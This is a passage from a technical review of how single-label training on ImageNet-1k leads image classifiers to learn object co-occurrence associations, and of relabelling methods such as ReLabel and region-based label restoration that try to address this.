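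Photographs whose original label is wrong give clearer evidence of a habit specific to ImageNet-1k. Annotators rejected the original label on 4,150 photographs, and EVA-02 repeats the rejected label on at least a third of them. This minimum follows from the change in its accuracy under the new labels. EVA-02 gains about 1,400 correct answers where the new labels replace wrong ones, and more where they add second objects, yet its overall accuracy rises by only 0.05 points. It must therefore lose nearly as many correct answers as it gains, and it can lose them only where it had matched a rejected label. GPT-5.4, which is far less accurate overall, gives a valid answer more often than EVA-02 on these photographs. Some of the rejected labels may be mistakes that anyone could make, such as confusing two kinds of snake, so repeating them isn't always a sign of having learned ImageNet's errors.

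If networks improve partly by learning these habits, their accuracy should rise less when any valid label counts as correct. Beyer and colleagues ordered their networks by accuracy on the original labels and fitted a line to each half. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points of any-label accuracy on ReaL in the weaker half, but only 0.51 in the stronger half. Learned habits probably don't account for the whole slowdown, because the ReaL labels also contain errors, which leave less room for improvement near the top.

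Tsipras and colleagues also found that these associations do not always help networks predict the label. For some pairs of classes whose objects very often appear in the same photographs, networks do poorly on one or both. If two objects appear together just as often under either label, a network cannot use their presence to predict which one is the ImageNet-1k label.

### When the label is not the main object

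In 650 multi-object photographs, most of Tsipras and colleagues' workers chose a main object other than the one the original label described. The networks still predicted the original label for these photographs much more often than a random choice among the objects would. This suggests that they do not rely only on naming the most prominent object, which could predict the original label if the label usually described that object.

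Some of the 650 may not involve a second object. A worker who sees a dog with a ball may correctly choose the dog as the main object but pick the wrong breed. The network then matches the label because it recognises breeds better than the worker, rather than because it favours less prominent objects.

In a better example, the networks answered "pickelhaube", a type of helmet, where workers tended to choose "military uniform". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the networks have learned that the helmet usually comes with a uniform, but not the reverse. If so, the networks could treat the uniform as evidence for the helmet.

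The networks may instead be responding to the helmet's distinctive appearance, as Tsipras and colleagues also mention. A network that recognises both objects is more likely to be correct if it names the rarer one. Suppose each class has 1,300 training photographs, 60% of those labelled "pickelhaube" show a uniform, and 1% of those labelled "military uniform" show the helmet. Then 780 photographs showing both objects are labelled "pickelhaube" and only 13 are labelled "military uniform". Answering "pickelhaube" whenever both are visible is correct 98% of the time, and the network can do this without treating a uniform as evidence of a helmet.

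Accuracy on photographs with both objects can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict the answer "pickelhaube". In photographs of soldiers in uniform without the helmet, the score for "pickelhaube" should rise relative to an unrelated class if the network treats the uniform as evidence, but not if it relies on the helmet alone. For the photographs that Tsipras and colleagues describe, reliance on the helmet alone seems at least as likely, because the helmet is in the picture and easy to recognise. Even so, the network has learned a convention about which object to name, and this convention would lower its accuracy on a collection labelled by main object.

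In a newer test by Volkov and colleagues, annotators could mark an object as dominant if a person would notice it immediately. In 323 multi-label photographs, all the dominant objects belong to one class. Gemma 4 predicts that class in 82.0% of them, GPT-5.4 in 79.6%, EVA-02 in 74.3% and EfficientNetV2 in 63.2%. This order is nearly the reverse of their order by overall accuracy, as one would expect if the supervised networks had learned to predict the objects labeled in ImageNet-1k instead of the ones people notice.

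Qwen3-VL doesn't fit this pattern, since it is also a general-purpose model but scores only 67.8%. With 323 photographs, a five-point difference could easily be chance, but the 19-point difference between Gemma 4 and EfficientNetV2 is unlikely to be. The annotators used the mark mainly to save work on photographs with many objects, so these 323 photographs aren't typical multi-label images.

### Wrong answers that name an absent object

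A learned association does the most obvious harm when the network names an object that isn't there, such as a teapot in a photograph of a cup. Peychev and colleagues try to identify such errors automatically. After accepting answers that match an overlapping class or a missing label, they go through four further explanations in order of severity:

- The network confused two similar classes, such as a cornet and a French horn.
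- The photograph shows something outside the 1,000 classes, and the network named a similar class.
- The object is an unusual example of its class.
- The network named a class that often shares photographs with a correct one but is absent from this photograph.

They call the last kind a spurious correlation and count any error still unexplained as a serious failure. Spurious correlations are much more common for artefacts than for organisms. Confusion between similar classes is more common for organisms, where it explains up to 88% of the remaining errors in some networks, compared with up to 50% for artefacts. This makes sense because furniture and tools appear together in rooms and on tables, while many of the animal classes are breeds and species that look alike.

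The method can miss associations because it assigns each error the mildest explanation that fits. If a cup leads a network to answer "coffeepot" for a teapot, and the two pots are in the same group of similar classes, the method counts the error as a confusion between similar classes. It also doesn't count associations that lead to correct answers. The method can also report an association that doesn't exist, since a network may name an object that often appears with the labeled one for some other reason, such as its shape. Only the tests that add or remove an object can show whether an association caused the answer.

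More accurate networks make a smaller share of serious errors. At the same accuracy, networks trained on larger collections also make fewer serious errors. Peychev and colleagues conclude that top-1 accuracy is still a useful measure of progress, although it understates how well a network performs. Their results don't show that better networks have weaker associations, because a network that recognises the teapot more reliably will make fewer visible errors even if a cup still raises the teapot's score.

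### The accuracy drop on ImageNetV2

ImageNetV2 follows ImageNet's original collection procedure, but networks score much lower on it than on the ImageNet validation set. Anzaku and colleagues argue that much of the drop comes from scoring photographs of several objects against a single label. They tested 315 networks from a public library: the 100 most accurate on the validation set and 215 others chosen to cover a wide range of designs and accuracies.

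When scored against one label per photograph, the networks lost between 6 and 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. Under any-label accuracy, they lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one point. Anzaku and colleagues take this as evidence that the well-known drop results largely from the scoring.

The greater number of multi-object photographs can't explain this much by itself. If a network's top-1 accuracy is d points lower on multi-object photographs, and their share of the collection rises by s, its overall accuracy falls by

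- fall in accuracy = d × s

If crowded photographs lower accuracy by 10 points, as Tsipras and colleagues found, and their share rises from 16% to 48%, as Anzaku and colleagues report, accuracy would fall by 10 × 0.32, or 3.2 points. That is about half of the smallest drop and less than a quarter of the largest. The rise of 4.4 points in Shankar and colleagues' figures would explain less than half a point. The effect would be larger if crowded photographs in ImageNetV2 lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, which is possible because each has more labels.

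Differences between the label sets probably explain part of the improvement. Because the ReaL labels for the validation photographs lack many valid classes, a network that names a second object is more likely to get credit for it on ImageNetV2. This raises its any-label accuracy there and shrinks the gap, even if it recognises objects no better. Measuring how much of the drop comes from multi-object photographs would require the same people to label both collections by the same rules.

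Anzaku and colleagues also compared photographs with the same number of labels. For photographs with two or more labels, the median any-label accuracy was slightly higher on ImageNetV2. But networks usually did worse on ImageNetV2 when tested on whether they ranked all the valid classes highly. Anzaku and colleagues accept that the share of multi-label photographs doesn't explain the whole drop. This conflicts with their conclusion that networks do equally well or better on ImageNetV2 on average.

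Earlier work by Engstrom and colleagues offers another explanation for the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2. The dataset's photographs were chosen so that crowd workers accepted their labels about as often as those of the validation set. With only a few workers per photograph, the measured acceptance rate is noisy, and matching on it can let in photographs that are harder than they appear. Correcting for this left only 3.6 percentage points of the drop unexplained. The two explanations may overlap, since workers may also accept the labels of cluttered photographs less often.

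### Composites of unrelated objects

A network that ranks "monitor", "keyboard" and "desk" highly for a photograph of an office may have recognised all three objects, or recognised one and inferred the others. To reduce the help from context, Anzaku and colleagues created PatchML by cutting objects out of the validation photographs and placing two, three, four, six or nine of them at random on a black background. In these composites, a teapot is no more likely to appear beside a cup than beside a shark. Each of PatchML's five versions has about 72,000 composites.

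For a composite with nine labels, they compare the network's nine highest-scoring classes with the labels. Softmax doesn't stop a network from ranking all nine objects in the top nine. Their best network, a version of EVA, does this in several of the examples they show and misses one object in others. So a network whose final training used one label per photograph can still have learned to recognise several objects at once.

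It is hard to judge how well networks do this in general, because the scores that Anzaku and colleagues report don't match their definition. They define the accuracy for one composite as the share of all 1,000 classes that the network correctly predicts as present or absent. They then average over composites with the same number of labels, and then over those groups. A network that gets all nine objects in a composite wrong predicts nine absent classes and misses nine present ones, but it is right about the other 982, so it scores 98.2%. With fewer objects, a completely wrong answer scores even higher. Every network would therefore score above 98%, yet the best reported score is 74.5% and the tenth best is 67.1%.

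They must have calculated something else. One possibility is the share of the labelled objects that appear among the network's top classes. Another is a common measure for multi-label data, the number of correct classes divided by the number of different classes in the labels and the answer combined. If an image has nine labelled objects and the network gives nine classes, six of them correct, the first measure is 67% and the second is 50%, because the labels and the answer contain 12 different classes. A score of 74.5% would mean that the best network finds about three quarters of the objects under the first definition and about 85% under the second. The same uncertainty affects a result for ImageNetV2, where Anzaku and colleagues report a drop of only 0 to 6 points under this score.

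The ranking of the networks is still informative if Anzaku and colleagues used the same calculation for all of them. VOLO-D5 ranks 56th of the 315 networks by top-1 accuracy but third on the composites. Anzaku and colleagues note that the ten best networks on the composites all had some training signal beyond one label per photograph, such as separate labels for parts of the picture or features from a model trained on pictures and text. The results for these ten are therefore weak evidence of what a network can learn from single labels alone.

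The median scores are lower on the composites than on real photographs with several labels. They may be lower because the composites lack the context that normally helps networks, but the black backgrounds and resized objects are also unlike anything in the networks' training. Even a network that ranks a teapot and a shark first and second may give "teapot" a higher score when a cup replaces the shark.

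## Training with the missing labels restored

If single labels lead a network to treat cups as evidence for teapots, labelling every object might weaken that association. Relabelling all the training photographs by hand costs too much, so researchers have changed the training to reduce the harm from missing labels, or used a second network to fill them in. These methods raise accuracy, and filling in the labels helps most on photographs of several objects. But higher accuracy doesn't show that the association is weaker.

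### Removing photographs with doubtful labels

The last two experiments of Beyer and colleagues add no labels. In one, they replaced softmax with sigmoids, but the cup on the tea table is still treated as absent. In the other, they divided the training set into ten parts, trained a strong network called BiT-L on nine of them, and used it to predict the labels in the tenth. They repeated this for each part and removed every photograph whose label differed from the prediction, about 10% of the total.

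If BiT-L predicts "teapot" for the tea table, the photograph stays in the training set with its cups still unlabelled. In the invented collection of teapots, cups and dogs, BiT-L would probably learn to predict "teapot" for all 400 photographs with both a teapot and a cup, so cleaning would remove the 100 labelled "cup". The best output for "teapot" on photographs with both objects would rise from 0.75 to 1.00. A cup would still be just as strong evidence for "teapot" over "dog", because cleaning wouldn't change how often cups appear in photographs with those two labels.

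The table gives ResNet-50's any-label accuracy on ReaL after training runs of three lengths.

| Training | 90 passes | 270 passes | 900 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, all photographs | 82.5% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| Sigmoid, all photographs | 83.0% | 83.9% | 82.7% |
| Softmax, cleaned set | 82.8% | 83.7% | 83.3% |
| Sigmoid, cleaned set | 83.1% | 84.3% | 84.1% |

The two changes together add 0.6 points after 90 passes and 2.5 after 900. Long training makes memorisation more likely, which may be why removing doubtful labels helps more in long runs. When Yun and colleagues trained on the same cleaned set for 300 passes in their own setup, top-1 accuracy rose from 77.5% to 78.1%, but any-label accuracy stayed at 83.6%. That would fit the invented example, where cleaning makes the choice of label more consistent without helping the classifier name more objects.

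### Learning from one known label per photograph

Single-positive learning treats the label as one object known to be present and every other class as unknown. To study it, Cole and colleagues took collections with complete labels and kept one randomly chosen label per photograph. They scored the networks by mean average precision (mAP). Average precision measures how consistently the test photographs that show an object come first when sorted by the network's score for that object. mAP averages this over all classes, and a perfect score is 100.

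The table shows their mAP on MS-COCO for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. One set of runs trained only the last layer.

| Labels used in training | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| One object named, other objects ignored | 67.0 | 70.5 |
| One object named, other objects counted as absent | 62.3 | 64.1 |

In all three cases, the network also learns which classes are truly absent. Naming only one object lowers the score by 5.3 points when training changes the whole network, and counting the other objects as absent lowers it by another 6.4. Leaving the cup on the tea table out of the loss would therefore avoid much of the harm, even if nobody named it. But this requires knowing to leave "cup" out, and Cole and colleagues knew which classes to leave out only because they had the complete labels.

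The total drop is 11.7 points when the whole network is trained and 7.7 when only the last layer is trained. Cole and colleagues suggest that false absences do more damage when they can alter the network's features. The figures support this only in part, because false absences account for 1.7 of the additional 4.0 points, and the smaller number of named objects accounts for the other 2.3.

They also tested methods that don't need the complete labels. Label smoothing changes the target for every unnamed class from 0 to 0.05. If the network gives "cup" a probability of 0.98, the push against it falls only from 0.98 to 0.93, but the push stops once the probability reaches 0.05. Smoothing raises the whole-network result from 64.1 to 66.9. Another method stores a guess for every class in every photograph. The guess for "cup" starts near 0.5, and training adjusts the guesses and the network's outputs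 to match each other, while keeping the average number of objects per photograph close to a known figure. This method reaches 66.3. When the researchers trained only the last layer first, smoothing reached 69.2 and the stored guesses 69.0, still more than six points below the result with complete labels.

ImageNet-1k may be harder, because its labels are not a random choice among the objects present. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators favor some objects, such as familiar or large ones. In ImageNet-1k, cups might go unlabeled in nearly all photographs of a certain kind, and deleting MS-COCO labels at random doesn't reproduce this.

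Chen and colleagues tested one such method, called large loss, on ImageNet-1k itself. It initially treats unnamed classes as absent. If the network gives an unnamed class such as "cup" a probability of 0.98, the loss for that class is about 4, whereas a class with a probability near zero adds almost no loss. The method takes an unusually large loss as a sign that the object is present, and either drops that term or changes the label to "present". It can find the cup only until the network learns to predict that unnamed cups are absent, which makes their loss small.

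This may be why it improved accuracy so little. When Chen and colleagues applied it for ten passes to a network already trained with the original labels, any-label accuracy on ReaL rose only from 84.1% to 84.2%.

Verelst and colleagues instead keep a running average of the network's outputs for each photograph. For the photograph of the tea table, the average starts at 1 for "teapot" and 0 for everything else, and moves a little towards the new output in each pass. A consistency loss penalises outputs that differ from this average. If the network often gives "cup" a fairly high score, the average for "cup" rises and the photograph moves up the ranking of those likely to contain a cup. For the highest-ranked photographs, training no longer counts the cup as absent.

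The number of photographs exempted in this way is a fixed multiple of the number that have the label, so the method assumes that every class goes unnamed about equally often. Cups go unnamed far more often than most classes. Only 50 validation photographs are labelled "cup", but 140 have cups according to ReaL. A plausible multiple is 1.23, the average number of labels per photograph in ReaL, and it would allow only about 62 photographs with cups.

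A spatial version keeps a separate average for each position in the photograph. When a crop shows only the cup, this version uses the averages for that part of the picture, where the score for "teapot" should have fallen over earlier passes. The original label still pushes "teapot" up in the same crop, so the two parts of the loss push the score in opposite directions.

Verelst and colleagues report that the spatial version improves mAP on ReaL over their own baseline. Chen and colleagues list its mAP as 82.2, well below the 87.1 that ordinary training reaches in their setup. They copied that figure from the original paper because the code was not available, so the difference may come from how the two teams trained their networks.

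Some later methods use relations between labels to infer the missing ones. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *The Demon is in Ambiguity*, apply single-positive learning to photographs labelled with one verb each, and link verbs of similar meaning inside the classifier. They report an improvement of more than 3% in mean average precision (mAP). A similar link between "teapot" and "cup" could help a network find unlabelled cups, but it would also build the association into the classifier.

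### ReLabel's map of labels by location

Yun and colleagues' method, ReLabel, creates new labels with a stronger network, EfficientNet-L2. It runs the network over each training photograph without the final pooling step, which gives 1,000 class scores at each position on a 15 by 15 grid. Storing all the scores would take about a terabyte, so ReLabel keeps the five highest at each position, which takes 10 gigabytes.

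For each random training crop of the tea table image, ReLabel averages the scores inside the crop, applies softmax, and replaces the original label with the resulting probabilities. A crop that shows only the cup might get a target of 0.8 for "cup" and 0.1 for "teapot", instead of 1 for "teapot". When a crop shows both objects, their targets can't both be close to 1, because the probabilities sum to one.

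ReLabel raises ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy from 77.5% to 78.9% and its any-label accuracy on ReaL from 83.6% to 85.0%. Yun and colleagues also trained with simpler versions of the labels.

| Target for each crop | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original label | 77.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2's top class for the whole photograph | 77.5% |
| EfficientNet-L2's probabilities for the whole photograph | 78.5% |
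| EfficientNet-L2's top class for the crop | 78.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2's probabilities for the crop | 78.9% |

Matching one label to each crop is enough to gain 0.9 points. For the tea table, this means labeling a crop of the cup "cup" instead of "teapot". A better single label for the whole photograph brings no gain, so ReLabel does not work simply by correcting wrong labels.

### How Chen and colleagues labelled the training set

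Chen and colleagues wanted a list of the objects in each training photograph. They first found regions that probably contained objects, without using any labels. DINOv3 and two earlier versions, all transformers that learned from unlabelled photographs, computed a list of features for each small square patch. MaskCut then compared the features of every pair of patches and used their similarity to divide the picture into an object and the rest.

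To find the division, MaskCut builds a table W with a value close to 0 for each pair of dissimilar patches and 1 for each similar pair. D contains the row totals of W on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. MaskCut solves

- (D − W)x = λDx

and takes the solution x with the second-smallest λ. This gives each patch a number, and similar patches tend to get similar numbers. Patches above the average form one group and the rest form the other. The object is normally the group that contains the patch with the most extreme number, unless that group covers too many corners of the picture. MaskCut then removes the object's patches and repeats the process, up to three or four times. On the tea table, it might find the teapot first and a cup next. No single group of settings worked for every photograph, so the team combined the regions from four.

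Chen and colleagues next average ReLabel's scores over each region and keep the regions where the probability of the original label is above 0.75. For the photograph of a guinea pig, a whole-image classifier gave three regions almost equal probabilities, but ReLabel's map gives them 0.99, 1.00 and 0.59, so they leave out the third.

They then train a small two-layer classifier on the remaining regions. It takes the average of DINOv3's features inside a region and learns to predict the original label, while DINOv3 stays unchanged. A cup in a photograph labelled "teapot" should fail the 0.75 test, so the classifier doesn't train on it as a teapot. It learns to recognise cups from photographs labelled "cup".

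After training, the classifier labels every region, including those the previous step left out. In a photograph labelled "Chesapeake Bay retriever", it recognises the dog and also finds a drake (probability 0.90), a minivan (0.54) and a garden cart (0.42). ReLabel's map has the retriever as the top class in all four places, although with a low probability in three.

Finally, they merge the regions into one target per class:

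- target for class c = the highest probability of c in any region, or 1 if c is the original label

The classifier gave a validation photograph labelled "teapot" a probability of 0.99 for "teapot" and 0.72 for "tray". A training photograph with these results would get a target of 1 for "teapot" and 0.72 for "tray". Training uses sigmoids, so both outputs can be high. Keeping the original label raised any-label accuracy after 100 passes from 84.3% to 84.7%.

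### Synonyms, parts and missed regions

Because each region gets one main class, the labels usually leave out synonyms and parts, such as a car's wheels. These omissions matter little for associations between distinct objects, but they lower the labels' measured accuracy.

Chen and colleagues tried to repair the labels using ReaL's list of overlapping class pairs. One version adds a target for the partner class in proportion to how often the two classes share photographs, so a photograph labeled "convertible" gets a positive target for "car wheel" even if no wheel is visible. This raises ResNet-50's any-label accuracy on ReaL from 85.6% to 85.8%, but the team left it out of the main results because the correction uses statistics from the same labels used to score the network. If such a rule also covered distinct objects, it would add "cup" to photographs of teapots even when no cup was present,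 because the two often appear together.

Missed regions are a greater problem for the tea table. When two objects touch, MaskCut can put them in one region, which then gets one main label, so a cup in front of a teapot could be left without a label. Chen and colleagues looked at photographs where ReaL had labels that theirs lacked, and attributed 18% of the cases to small, hidden or touching objects. In another 6%, the classifier gave the right class a probability below 0.5. Training uses the probabilities without this cut-off, so some of these weaker labels still affect it.

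### Gains on crowded photographs and on other collections

With the new labels, ResNet-50's any-label accuracy on ReaL rises from 84.0% to 85.6%, and its top-1 accuracy from 77.6% to 78.7%. On ImageNetV2, any-label accuracy rises from 77.4% to 81.0%. The table shows mAP on ReaL by the number of labels per photograph.

| Training labels | One | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 60.8 |
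| Original, with the large-loss method | 90.7 | 71.4 | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| ReLabel | 91.2 | 73.2 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | 91.3 | 74.3 | 65.3 | 64.0 |

The gain is 0.7 points on photographs with one label and between 3.2 and 3.6 on the others. Better recognition in general could also explain some of this difference, because crowded photographs leave more room for improvement. ReLabel achieves about two thirds of the gain on photographs with two labels, although its targets for each crop must add up to one.

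Chen and colleagues then tested larger networks, including three sizes of vision transformer (ViT). They also trained each network further on MS-COCO and on Pascal VOC, a smaller collection with 20 classes and several labels per photograph. Each cell gives the result with the original labels, then the result with the new ones. The ResNets trained on the original labels use label smoothing here, so the first ResNet-50 result is slightly higher than before.

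| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Any-label accuracy, ReaL | COCO mAP | VOC mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.2%, 78.7% | 84.1%, 85.6% | 77.0, 78.9 | 89.2, 90.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.3%, 80.2% | 84.7%, 86.7% | 79.5, 80.2 | 90.4, 92.2 |
| ViT-small | 81.4%, 82.0% | 87.0%, 88.1% | 79.1, 83.3 | 91.0, 93.3 |
| ViT-base | 83.7%, 83.4% | 88.2%, 88.8% | 83.0, 84.7 | 92.7, 94.5 |
| ViT-large | 84.6%, 84.3% | 88.6%, 89.3% | 84.8, 86.4 | 93.4, 95.0 |

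The largest gains on the other collections are 4.2 points on COCO and 2.3 on VOC, both for ViT-small. The comparison is less exact for the transformers than for the ResNets, because Chen and colleagues used published networks trained on the original labels and had to change how training blends photographs for the new labels.

The two largest transformers lose 0.3 points of top-1 accuracy while their any-label accuracy rises. Chen and colleagues suggest that their training settings, which others had tuned for single labels, may not suit the new labels, or that larger networks need longer training. The drop could also occur because the networks become worse at predicting which object has the original ImageNet-1k label. If a network is trained to give both the teapot and the cup a high score, it is trained less strongly to rank the one with the original label first. The targets still carry some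 information about which label is the original, because that label always gets 1 and an added label usually gets less.

Much of the gain on ReaL doesn't require training from scratch. When Chen and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on the original labels and trained it for 20 more passes with the new ones, its any-label accuracy reached 85.4%. The network probably already had features for many second objects and needed only a little more training to stop suppressing their classes. On the other collections, full training with the new labels gave about twice the average gain of this shorter training.

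They also measured how diverse the features are in the layer before the logits. Their entropy estimate is higher when each photograph's features lie further from those of its nearest neighbours. On ImageNet, the estimate rises from 1,705 to 2,034 for ResNet-50 and from 562 to 791 for ViT-base. It also rises for both networks on COCO and VOC.

This makes sense for photographs like the tea table. With only the label "teapot", training doesn't require a network to distinguish a teapot with cups from a teapot alone, and can push their features together. With both "teapot" and "cup" as labels, the network has to keep those features apart. Greater diversity may help explain the better results on other collections. But a network that recognises the cup and also counts it as evidence for the teapot could have equally diverse features. The estimate can also rise because the feature values are larger,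 unless the features are first scaled to the same length.

### Knowledge passed on from the labelling network

The added labels come from networks that are stronger than most of the networks trained on them. Training on another network's outputs, called knowledge distillation, can raise accuracy even when every object already has a label. The outputs also indicate which classes look alike, such as which other breeds a terrier resembles.

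Chen and colleagues rely on two such networks. DINOv3 provides the features for their classifier, which reaches 88.6% any-label accuracy on ReaL when given whole photographs. EfficientNet-L2 affects which regions they train on, through ReLabel's map. The team says it trained the classifier with ImageNet-1k labels alone, but according to Yun and colleagues, EfficientNet-L2 had also been trained on JFT-300M.

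The simpler versions of ReLabel rule out the explanation that the stronger network only corrects wrong labels, but they don't rule out distillation, since EfficientNet-L2 still has to identify what each crop contains. The quality of the labeling network also matters a great deal. With labels from the weaker EfficientNet-B1, ResNet-50's accuracy fell to 76.1%, lower than with the original labels.

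Yun and colleagues also compared ReLabel with ordinary distillation, in which the stronger network labels each crop during training. When EfficientNet-B7 labeled the crops, ResNet-50 reached 79.0%, about the same as with ReLabel, but training took almost six times as much computation. Ordinary distillation also gives a crop of the cup a high target for "cup", so this comparison can't separate the effect of restoring labels from the effect of other knowledge the stronger network passes on.

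A better comparison uses one labelling network in two ways. ResNet-50 trained on the original labels scored 84.1% on ReaL. Chen and colleagues raised this to 84.9% by training on a ReLabel-style map from their region classifier, and to 85.6% by training on explicit label sets from the same classifier. Almost half of the 1.5-point gain therefore depends on how training uses the labels, though the two versions differ in several ways, including the loss and whether the labels follow the crop.

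The results for larger networks are consistent with some distillation, since a network that is as accurate as the region classifier has less to learn from its labels. With the original labels, ViT-large already has 88.6% any-label accuracy, the same as the region classifier, and it gains only 0.7 points from the restored labels. With larger input images, it starts at 89.8% and gains nothing. Larger networks may also gain less because they already recognised more of the second objects.

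People labelled the objects in MS-COCO, so the 11.7-point difference that Cole and colleagues found there between complete and single labels can't come from distillation from a labelling network. Yun and colleagues also used people's outlines of the COCO objects to match the labels to each crop, which raised ResNet-50's mAP from 69.0 to 73.2. Complete labels and labels that match the crop can therefore both help without distillation. These gains may be larger than on ImageNet-1k, since COCO photographs contain more objects.

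A clearer test on ImageNet-1k would be to train one network on the classifier's probabilities for the original object alone and another on its probabilities for every region. Comparing the two networks would show how much the other objects add, because both networks would learn from the same classifier.

### Whether a cup still counts as evidence for a teapot

None of these results come from measuring how the score for "teapot" changes when a cup is added to a photograph or removed from one. Higher mAP on COCO can't replace that test, because the COCO test photographs contain the objects that usually appear together.

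The three-class example shows why restoring the labels might even strengthen the association. With complete labels and sigmoids, a cup no longer takes probability from a visible teapot. But suppose the network again misses 20% of the teapots. Among the photographs where it detects only a cup, 80 are now labelled "teapot" and 10 "dog". Where it detects neither a cup nor a teapot, 140 are labelled "teapot" and 990 "dog", as before. Detecting a cup therefore multiplies the odds of "teapot" against "dog" by about 57, compared with 42 under the single labels. The association is stronger because the 100 photographs once labelled only "cup" are now labelled "teapot" as well.

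Cropping can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues make one set of labels for the whole photograph and use it for every random crop, so a crop that shows only the cup still has a target of 1 for "teapot". ReLabel avoids this by changing the target to match each crop. This difference may explain why mixing the original label back in lowered ReLabel's top-1 accuracy from 78.9% to 78.3%, while keeping the original label helped Chen and colleagues' models.

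The labelling network can also pass its own associations on to the new network. DINOv3 mixes information between patches, so the features inside the cup's region may contain traces of the teapot beside it. Chen and colleagues consider this a likely reason some of their regions have the right label but cover the wrong part of the photograph. If the classifier labels a blurred object "cup" partly because it is next to a teapot, the new network trains on that label as ground truth.

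The closest thing to a direct test is a background challenge that Yun and colleagues ran on ReLabel. The challenge puts objects on backgrounds from other photographs, chosen to cause errors. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 34.6%, a much larger gain than on ordinary photographs, which suggests that it relied less on the surroundings. Yun and colleagues attribute the improvement to labels that match each crop. But they didn't run the challenge on the simpler versions of the labels, so the improvement could also come from EfficientNet-L2. Changing the background also doesn't isolate the effect of one partner object.

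## Associations in models trained with several labels or with captions

The experiments with restored labels left open whether a cup still raises a network's score for "teapot". Models whose training data named several objects from the start can help show whether single labels cause such associations or only add to them. The case against the single label has five premises:

1. Many photographs show objects from several classes.
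2. Each label names only one of them.
3. The same classes keep appearing together, so cups are more common in photographs labelled "teapot" than in photographs labelled "dog".
4. When the network can't clearly recognise the teapot, using the cup lowers its loss.
5. The network can form features that respond to cups.

Training will make a cup count as evidence for "teapot" over "dog" whether each photograph's label names one object or all of them. Labelling every object doesn't change which objects appear together, and using the cup still lowers the loss when the teapot is hard to see. In the invented collection of teapots, cups and dogs, complete labels raised the cup's effect on the odds from 42 to 57. They also make the network more likely to form cup features, because every photograph of a cup now trains it to detect one.

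Training with single labels also teaches a classifier a convention about which object to name. Training with complete labels and a sigmoid output for each class should remove this convention, but the classifier should still associate objects that appear together wherever it recognizes them imperfectly.

### Objects without their usual partner

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, studied networks trained on several labels per photograph. Their main collection was COCO-Stuff, which adds labels for backgrounds such as road and ceiling to the MS-COCO photographs and has 171 categories in all. They trained a ResNet-50 with a separate yes-or-no loss for each category, then looked for the categories that depended most on a partner. For a category b and a possible partner z, they calculated

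- bias(b, z) = (average probability of b in photographs with both b and z) / (average probability of b in photographs with b but not z)

They used a fifth of the training photographs, held out for this purpose. For each category b, they considered only objects that appear in at least 20% of the photographs of b, and chose the one with the highest ratio as its partner. The 20 categories with the highest ratios became the test set. Skateboards with a person have a ratio of 7.4, so the network gives "skateboard" about seven times the probability when a person is there. Cups with a dining table have a ratio of 1.8, the lowest of the 20.

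On the test photographs, mAP for these categories was 66.2 when the partner was present and 24.5 when it was absent. This gap exaggerates the effect, because average precision depends on how many photographs show the object. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, an independent attempt to reproduce the results, report that 984 test photographs show skis with a person, 9 show skis without one, and 39,511 show no skis.

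Suppose that 40 of the photographs without skis score higher than every photograph with skis, with or without a person. Average precision would then be about 87 for the 984 photographs of skis with a person and about 11 for the 9 without one, even though the network recognises skis equally well in both groups. The reported scores are 91.5 and 2.8, so much of the difference for skis could come from the unequal numbers of photographs. Most of the other pairs are less lopsided, and for 13 of the 20, training photographs with the partner outnumber those without it by less than nine to one.

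The ratio of probabilities doesn't have this problem, but it compares different photographs. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without a person are photographed from more varied viewpoints, which could itself make them harder to recognise.

A further experiment kept the number of training photographs fixed for each of the 20 categories and varied the share that show the object without its partner. The ordinary classifier did poorly on objects alone when that share was small, and improved as it grew. The labels were complete throughout, so the change came from the photographs. Some of the improvement may come from more training on objects in unusual settings, but that is part of the same problem, since frequent pairing leaves fewer such photographs to train on.

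The ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, so the experiments don't show what a network would learn if it never saw a single-label photograph. But even after 100 passes through COCO-Stuff with complete labels, the network still depended on the objects that usually appear with an object to recognize it.

### Two remedies and their costs

Singh and colleagues tried two ways to weaken these associations. The first uses maps of where the network detects each category. When a photograph contains both objects of a pair, an extra loss penalises overlap between their maps, measured by multiplying the maps position by position and adding up the results. A skateboard's map should then cover the skateboard rather than the rider. The network could reduce this loss by moving both maps to irrelevant places, so another term keeps each map close to the one from ordinary training. Kim and colleagues found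 that the maps still drifted away from the objects at the published settings, and had to make this term ten times stronger.

The other remedy splits the network's last 2,048 features into two halves. When an object appears with its partner, training uses both halves as usual. When the object appears without its partner, training replaces one half with its recent average and leaves that half's weights unchanged, so the network has to recognise the object from the other half. Photographs of the object without its partner also count for more in the loss. Their weight is the square root of the ratio of photographs with the partner to photographs without it, with a minimum of 3. The training set has 2,180 photographs of skis with a person and 29 without, so each of the 29 gets a weight of about 8.7. The trained network uses all its features for every photograph.

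The table gives mAP for the 20 categories and includes three simpler changes to training.

| Training | Object alone, Singh and colleagues | Object alone, Kim and colleagues | With partner, Singh and colleagues | With partner, Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Partner's label removed where both appear | 25.2 | 24.5 | 65.9 | 64.6 |
| Photographs with both objects removed | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |
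| Objects alone weighted ten times | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Separate maps | 26.4 | 26.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Split features | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |

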